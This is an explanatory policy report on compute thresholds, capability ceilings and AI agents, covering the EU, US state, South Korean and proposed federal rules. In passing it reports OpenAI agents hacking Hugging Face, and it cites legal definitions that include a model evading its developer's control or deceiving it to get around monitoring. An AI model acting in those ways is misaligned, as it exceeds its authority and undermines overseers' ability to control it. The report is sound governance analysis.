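# Regulating AI by compute thresholds and capability ceilings: what such rules can and cannot govern about deployed agents

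## What are compute thresholds, capability ceilings and deployed agents?

A compute threshold places extra legal duties on companies that use more than a set amount of computation to train an AI model. These duties can include notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. A capability ceiling forbids models above a certain level of ability. Lawmakers wrote the first compute thresholds in 2023 and 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions. Companies now also sell agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as sending email, editing files or paying invoices, with limited human oversight. What does a law based on training computation control once a model is acting in the world?

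One view is that a law based on compute thresholds or capability ceilings determines who may build or run the most powerful models, but does not settle what the agents built on them do. Judging this view requires some arithmetic and an understanding of how an agent works.

### Counting the computation

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, notes that people use "compute" to mean both hardware and the amount of calculation a task uses. Thresholds mostly concern the amount, which is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare total compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia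 A100, a chip common in AI data centres, with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the model afterwards. A simple estimate covers both, and it follows from how a language model works. The model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and it handles text in short pieces called tokens. To process one token it makes a "forward pass", in which each parameter enters roughly one multiplication and one addition: 2 FLOP per parameter. In training, a "backward pass" follows, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text:

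training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, derives the formula this way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept it as one way for companies to work out whether they have crossed the EU's threshold.

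Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 33,000 A100s running for a week at top speed. (Real training runs reach only 20% to 60% of top speed, so they take longer or need more chips.) Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between the two.

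A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a small language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100. At half the chip's top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulators because it reveals less about a model's design and works with any training technique. The two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some inputs. A developer can also project either figure before training starts, which is a large part of the appeal for anyone who wants to act before a model exists.

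Running the model needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for the 70-billion-parameter model. An agent on a long job, reading files, writing code and checking the results, might process a million tokens, which would take about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. About 45 million such tasks would use as much compute as the training run. Because training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running takes about 2, a model of any size matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

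A product with a million customers reaches 45 million tasks after an average of 45 tasks per customer. None of that use adds to the model's training compute, which is the figure a threshold applies to. That figure changes only if the developer trains the model further.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the text. That compute grows as texts get longer. The omission makes little difference for Llama 3.1, which trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with around 5% of its training on passages of 131,000. A detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues puts its training at 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% above the simple estimate. The gap is likely to be wider for an agent that keeps a long history in its context, so 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP for a million-token task is better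 read as a minimum. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters, so such a model can be much bigger than its FLOP figure suggests.

Bigger differences come from deciding what counts as "training". Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a mass of text. They argue that later fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that developers do it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. That was a fair description in 2024, but it is less accurate now. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning. EU law counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model.

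The Commission's guidelines draw fine distinctions about which compute counts toward a model's total. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, run safety evaluations, or conduct failed experiments that only informed the staff. They also exclude the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a large model's outputs. A small model can therefore owe much of its ability to a very large training run that isn't counted in its total.

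The Commission also allows an error of 30% either way, so a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be on either side of the EU's threshold. That is tolerable for a rule that only opens an inquiry, but would be harder to defend in a rule that made the model illegal.

Newer models can also use inference compute to work through a problem at length before they answer, which improves their performance. This is one reason Erben and colleagues see the boundary between training and deployment as "rapidly dissolving". The training compute figure leaves out both this inference compute and the software and tools around the model.

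### Thresholds, caps and ceilings

The legal effect of a compute figure depends on whether it is a threshold or a cap. Suppose a rule sets its line at 10^25 FLOP and a company plans to train the 405-billion-parameter model above, which would take 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the line is a compute threshold, the company may train the model but must meet whatever duties the law attaches. A compute cap is an amount that no one may exceed, so under a cap the company may not train the model.

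Pistillo and colleagues describe the compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and Heim and Koessler give it much the same role. Heim and Koessler would have regulators use compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, because it is easy to measure and known early. Tests of the finished model would then help decide which safeguards it needs. They would let a regulator require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as it can lift them later if the model proves harmless.

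Caps appear mainly in proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify such agreements, sorts their limits into "strict" ones, above which an activity is prohibited, and "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Scher's proposal, for example, uses both, regulating training runs from 10^22 FLOP and prohibiting them above 10^24. Some proposals also limit the speed of a computing cluster, measured in FLOP/s. This differs from a limit on training runs because a cluster can also run models.

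A capability threshold is a level of ability, measured by testing rather than by FLOP count, at which a developer must add safeguards before continuing. One example is the ability to break into computer networks without help. The developer may still build and sell the model once the safeguards are in place.

A capability ceiling limits how capable a model may be and offers no such way past that limit. Rule-makers can define the limit by tests, by a proxy such as compute, or by both. A compute cap is the simplest version, but it works as a ceiling only to the extent that compute tracks capability. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed cap will admit more capable models each year. To keep the ceiling at the same level of capability, rule-makers have to keep lowering the cap.

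### Inside an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. The system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent does not have the limit, so it asks the user for permission to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, reads it, adjusts its plan and continues.

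The model does the reading and planning here. It runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop for acting. (Anthropic calls this a "harness".) The scaffold can also include standing instructions, for example to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Without a connection to the expense software, the model could read a receipt but not file it. Permissions determine which of these steps the agent may take alone. In Anthropic's products, users can always allow an action, require approval each time, or block it.

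| Layer | Its part in the expense claim | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the receipts, plans the steps | The developer that trained it |
| Scaffold | Runs the loop, carries the instructions | The company that builds the agent, which may also be the developer |
| Tools | Expense system, shared drive, email | The firms that supply them; the deployer chooses which to connect |
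| Permissions | Which files the agent may open, whether it may submit unasked | The deployer, and often the user |
| User | Sets the task, answers the agent's questions | The employee |

The deployer in this table is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the employer.

Anthropic says that most policy discussion focuses on the model, although an agent's behaviour depends on every layer. A model developer has an obvious interest in saying so, because it spreads the responsibility. But academic researchers with no model to sell reached a similar view in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only the American frontier companies and some Chinese developers used their own models. The other firms sold agents built on models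 that another company had trained, and nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among models from several suppliers.

The division of control over an agent varies widely between products. OpenAI builds both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which it runs. HubSpot, which sells software for sales and marketing teams, supplies a kit for building agents called Breeze. OpenAI provides the model, HubSpot provides the surrounding software, and the business customer fills in templates that specify what the agent should do. Actions need human approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a database record changes, can run without it. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of the platform and the business user. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. None of the companies has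 much control over the outside tools and websites its agent interacts with.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers two terms for what these outer layers determine. An agent's "action-space" is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Its "autonomy" is how far it can choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a person is involved. An agent that can only read a customer database and one that can also change it may run on the same model, and so have the same training compute.

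### Regulating the model or the system

Model-level regulation is triggered by or directed at a model's properties. It includes compute thresholds, compute caps and tests of a model's abilities, and its duties fall mainly on the developer. System-level regulation is directed at an AI system as built and used in a particular setting. Its duties can fall on the company that assembles the agent, the deployer, or both. Heim and Koessler treat the trained parameters and source code as the model and everything beyond them as the system, though they note that no common definition exists.

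An agent falls on the system side of that line. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent built on another firm's model creates two regulated objects, and that different companies are often responsible for each. In their analysis, the legal requirements for the agent depend on the field it works in, the kind of external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect. None of these can be determined from the number of parameters or training tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example could answer questions about late parcels at one company and rank job applicants at another, and its training compute would be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases.

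Model-level rules can still affect how agents behave. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing to ask, and each product built on the model inherits that habit. A law that requires developers to test for such habits, or correct bad ones, would therefore affect many agents at once. But the employer decides, in its own software, whether the expense agent may approve claims as well as file them, and the developer may never learn which setting the employer chose.

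## What do existing and proposed laws require once a threshold is crossed?

The compute limits in the laws now in force are all thresholds, not caps. Several bills before the US Congress would let the government stop a release. They differ on who would hold that power and what that person would have to show before using it.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, July 2026), a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Whether a model counts as general-purpose also depends partly on compute. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives the working test as more than 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate language.

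The duties fall on the provider, the Act's word for the developer. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to test it adversarially by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

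A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act, developers should know this before training ends, because they have to allocate the compute in advance. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses none.

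The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Besides parameters, data and compute, the criteria in Annex XIII include the number of business users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The last two are the closest the classification comes to addressing agents. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act itself. The threshold in the July 2026 text was still 10^25.

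The Commission's 2025 guidelines address both which compute counts and when a company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider itself. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the indicative test as whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold. Fine-tuning that used 1% of the original compute would fall short of the one-third mark by a factor of about 33.

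A company that modifies a model often cannot know how much compute the original model's training used. In that case, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that exceeds the threshold normally has to document only its own changes, but if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer's later work on its own model is part of that model's lifecycle.

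A firm that builds an agent by adding a scaffold, tools and permissions to a model does no training, so its modification counts as zero under this test, no matter how much more the agent can do.

### California and New York: 10^26 operations and $500 million

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times the EU's. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The largest Llama 3.1 model used less than two-fifths of that amount. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

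Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

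Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It describes how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside evaluators. The company chooses the capability thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that doesn't publish its transparency report faces no fine under it.

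SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with "no meaningful human oversight", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Legislators were plainly thinking of models that act, but the law places its duties on whoever trained the model.

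A California State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments narrowed the state's law by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. The amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Legislature decides whether to adopt them, so California's compute threshold is harder to change than the EU's.

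New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The amendment adopted California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test, so the two laws now use similar tests. As of December 2026, the RAISE Act is not yet in force. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

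The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *AN ACT to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a repeat violation can bring a $3 million penalty. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the large developers pay its running costs. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file.

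The statement required by that last rule lists only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and nothing about the model's safety. The office has no stated power to refuse a complete statement, so the rule does not work as a licence. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The rule gives the state a register of who is running frontier models, which is useful when something goes wrong.

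Other states have followed the same pattern with mixed success. Utah's HB 286 set its threshold at 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on companies earning $500 million. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Illinois also has a frontier safety law (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

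### The revoked American order and South Korea's decree

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. According to SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals*, the order used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to compel companies to share their safety test results. It gave no one the power to block a model.

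Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. The decree sets that level at 10^26 FLOP and adds criteria on the state of the technology and its effects. Operators of covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act regulates systems rather than models, unlike the American state laws, but it also uses training compute to determine what it covers.

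### Bills that would let the government stop a release

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the federal bill closest to the state laws and uses the same 10^26 threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including publishing information about each model, managing severe risks, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits. Private "independent verification organizations", licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, would conduct the audits. Saxena reports that companies that only use AI tools built on other firms' platforms would have the lightest requirements. Most businesses running agents belong to that group.

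As introduced, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that ignored an order could face civil or criminal penalties. "Imminent" is a demanding standard. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent-verification model and supports the bill, asked for tools that would let the government make companies fix gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

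Agents entered the debate over this bill after an accident in the summer, when OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Representative Suhas Subramanyam then pressed for language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The original bill would also have barred states from imposing their own duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, but Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, has not formally signed on to it and is still in talks, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They call the bill the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

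Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, new in early December 2026, would reverse the burden. Its developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, after an evaluation by independent verification organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act a release goes ahead unless an official finds an imminent catastrophe, whereas under the MONITOR Act it waits until the regulator is satisfied. A regulator that is slow or unsure would therefore hold up a release under one bill and let it through under the other. (The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government staff do the testing themselves.)

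Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities useful in serious cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models.

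Anthropic circulated its own, weaker draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. The draft also overrode some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The FRONTIER Act describes the danger in similar words but lets the Commerce Secretary decide whether to block a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government may not have time to go to court before an imminent risk causes harm.

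None of these bills had passed by early December 2026, and any that fail to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect the new Congress to be eager to use its oversight powers. Congressman Ted Lieu's separate AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

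### What Washington did without a threshold law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that sorts models by capability. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's hacking ability and determines whether it is a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

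That same month, the US government used export rules to suspend access to two Anthropic models. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology and, for some purposes such as weapons work, how they may use it. US law applies them to transfers of technology and software as well as physical goods. The government can apply them to a finished model without waiting for Congress to define a frontier model or set a compute threshold.

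The suspension was a strong control on who could use a model because it cut off users regardless of whether their agents filed expense claims or searched for software flaws. It did not govern how an agent should behave for someone who still had access. Export rules are also a blunt substitute for a safety law, since Congress designed them to keep technology from particular recipients, not to judge whether a product is safe for ordinary customers.

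In September the administration turned to a one-page voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would hire external auditors and announce controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The promise about controls concerns what a model does while it is running, which few of the threshold laws address so directly, but there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

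### Before release, at release and during use

The table sorts the main duties by when they apply. The FRONTIER Act appears as introduced.

| Instrument | Before release | At release | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce systemic risks | Supply documentation to companies building on the model | Report serious incidents; keep assessing risks |
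| SB 53 (in force) | Publish a framework; assess catastrophic risks | Publish a transparency report | Report incidents within 15 days; send summaries on internal use |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | File a disclosure statement; publish a framework | Publish a transparency report | Report incidents within 72 hours; send summaries on internal use |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | Identify, assess and reduce risks | No separate duty | Monitor and respond to accidents |
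| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Plan for severe risks; undergo independent review | Publish information about the model | Report incidents; obey any suspension order |

The MONITOR Act and the American AI Security Act would add their main check before release, by making release depend on an outside review. Tests at that stage can cover the model and any scaffold the developer supplies, but not the permissions a customer chooses later.

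Unusually, California and New York also regulate internal use, when a developer runs a frontier model inside its own company. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight, and send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Internal use does not trigger the transparency report required for deployment, because both laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to others. The rules on internal use matter for agents because developers often run their newest models on their own research and code long before releasing them to customers.

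Neither law requires a similar summary about customers' agents. The state learns about those agents mainly through incident reports, and the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which requires a minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a customer's agent broke into another company's network and did $10 million of damage without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, neither state's law would require the developer to report it.

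## Is training compute a good test of which models need scrutiny?

The laws in force in the EU, California and South Korea are meant to reduce harm, but they all use training compute to pick out models. The argument for this is that more compute produces a model that predicts text better, better prediction brings new abilities, and some of those abilities are dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but they still think it is the best available measure for deciding which models to examine first.

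### From compute to ability

In pre-training, a language model learns by guessing the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it guesses. For each token, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm of that probability, and average the results. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. (Some researchers quote "perplexity" instead. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss.)

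Scaling laws are regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, often in a pattern close to this one:

loss ≈ E + A / C^α

A scaling law of the form L = E + A/C^α predicts a model's loss, L, from its training compute, C. E is a floor on the loss, since no model can predict text perfectly, and researchers fit A and α to their experiments. If α were 0.15, ten times more compute would remove about 29% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase would remove 29% of what was left. The returns shrink, but a developer can forecast them before spending the money. However, scaling laws only describe past training runs and aren't guaranteed to hold for future ones.

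Loss is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those losses. A regulator who learns that a company plans a record-sized training run can therefore expect a more able model without knowing what it will be able to do, which is a good reason to test the model.

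Risk also depends on factors outside the model that no scaling law predicts from training compute. Heim and Koessler point to how many people want to misuse the model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong.

### The practical case

Developers know the compute figure before training begins, so they can secure a model against theft while still training it. A cloud provider can confirm the figure from its records without seeing the model's design or data. Hiding a very large run would also be hard. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of thresholds, argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to brazenly lie to the government about it.

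A compute threshold also spares small developers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that training at the frontier costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised chips, so most universities and start-ups fall well below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. This protection weakens over time, because the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips has been doubling about every two years.

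Heim and Koessler would use training compute only to screen models, because they think a crude measure should trigger only light or reversible duties. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological assessment. The agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and studies the risk closely only if it does.

### Has the link held?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks compute is too unreliable even for this purpose. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She noted that no model then in use met the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order. In her view, the rule reflected a belief about future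 models and did little to check the harms of existing ones.

Heim and Koessler replied that a threshold above the current frontier is meant to catch the first models whose abilities nobody has seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that the largest training runs have since probably passed one such threshold, 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, and thought improvements made after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

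Later evidence gives Hooker more support on this point. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pre-training losses despite being almost three years apart. He attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later training and to models that reason before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a collection of the research group's findings, reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. Counting all training compute, as the EU and California do, would therefore still have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

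*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned of this situation. If pre-training stopped producing gains and companies found other ways to improve models, rules based on its scale would become less effective just as new risks appeared. But pre-training recovered. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The main source of OpenAI's progress shifted twice in under four years, while the EU's threshold did not change.

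This is a bigger problem for using compute to rank models than for using it as a filter. A filter only has to put each model on the right side of one line, and it can do that even if a model just above the line is better than one trained with three times as much compute.

### A measure that governments can read

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that chatbots caught governments off guard in 2022, and that governments chose compute because counting operations made AI "legible" to them. He borrows the term from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. States make a messy reality legible by simplifying it into units that officials can count, as France did after its revolution when it replaced local measures with standard ones.

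Legibility is useful in a first filter, and Ball does not claim that it is bad in itself. His stronger argument is about incentives. American banking law applies stricter rules to banks with more capital, and companies generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost, so developers already want to achieve the same result with less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball's example is an open model from Cohere that, he says, outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth of the parameters.

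Heim and Koessler answer that a developer cannot simply choose to use less compute, because with the methods available at any moment, that produces a weaker model. A developer can, however, deliberately lower a benchmark score without losing much real ability. Better methods do reduce the compute needed, but ordinary research would produce them even without a threshold. The largest companies have not used these gains to shrink their training runs, either. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Ball's argument applies best to the smaller companies that follow the largest ones.

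He sees two bad options for a regulator. If the threshold rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which he believes already take safety seriously, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If it stays fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry. Transformer's article supports a rising threshold. It proposes testing every model trained with more compute than the previous generation, and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous.

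The disagreement is largely about what the threshold is for. A threshold that rises over time suits a law meant to give early warning of abilities no model has had before, but not one meant to keep every model with a known dangerous ability under supervision. After the first company builds such a model, others will need less and less compute to do the same.

### How a fixed number ages

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed for a given ability "algorithmic progress", although better data also contributes to it. To measure it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by estimated capability. Within each group, it starts with the first model whose training compute is known, then picks out each later model that used less compute than any before it.

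A common estimate from Epoch AI is that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar estimates alongside it. Suppose a dangerous ability needed exactly 10^25 FLOP when a law set its threshold there. After two years, or three halvings, a developer could reach the ability with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. After four years, or six halvings, a sixty-fourth would be enough. The threshold would miss every model with this ability that used between the new requirement and 10^25 FLOP.

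More recent work suggests a faster rate. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, including later training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | FLOP needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year (Ho's low end) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
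| Halving every eight months (2.8 times a year) | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
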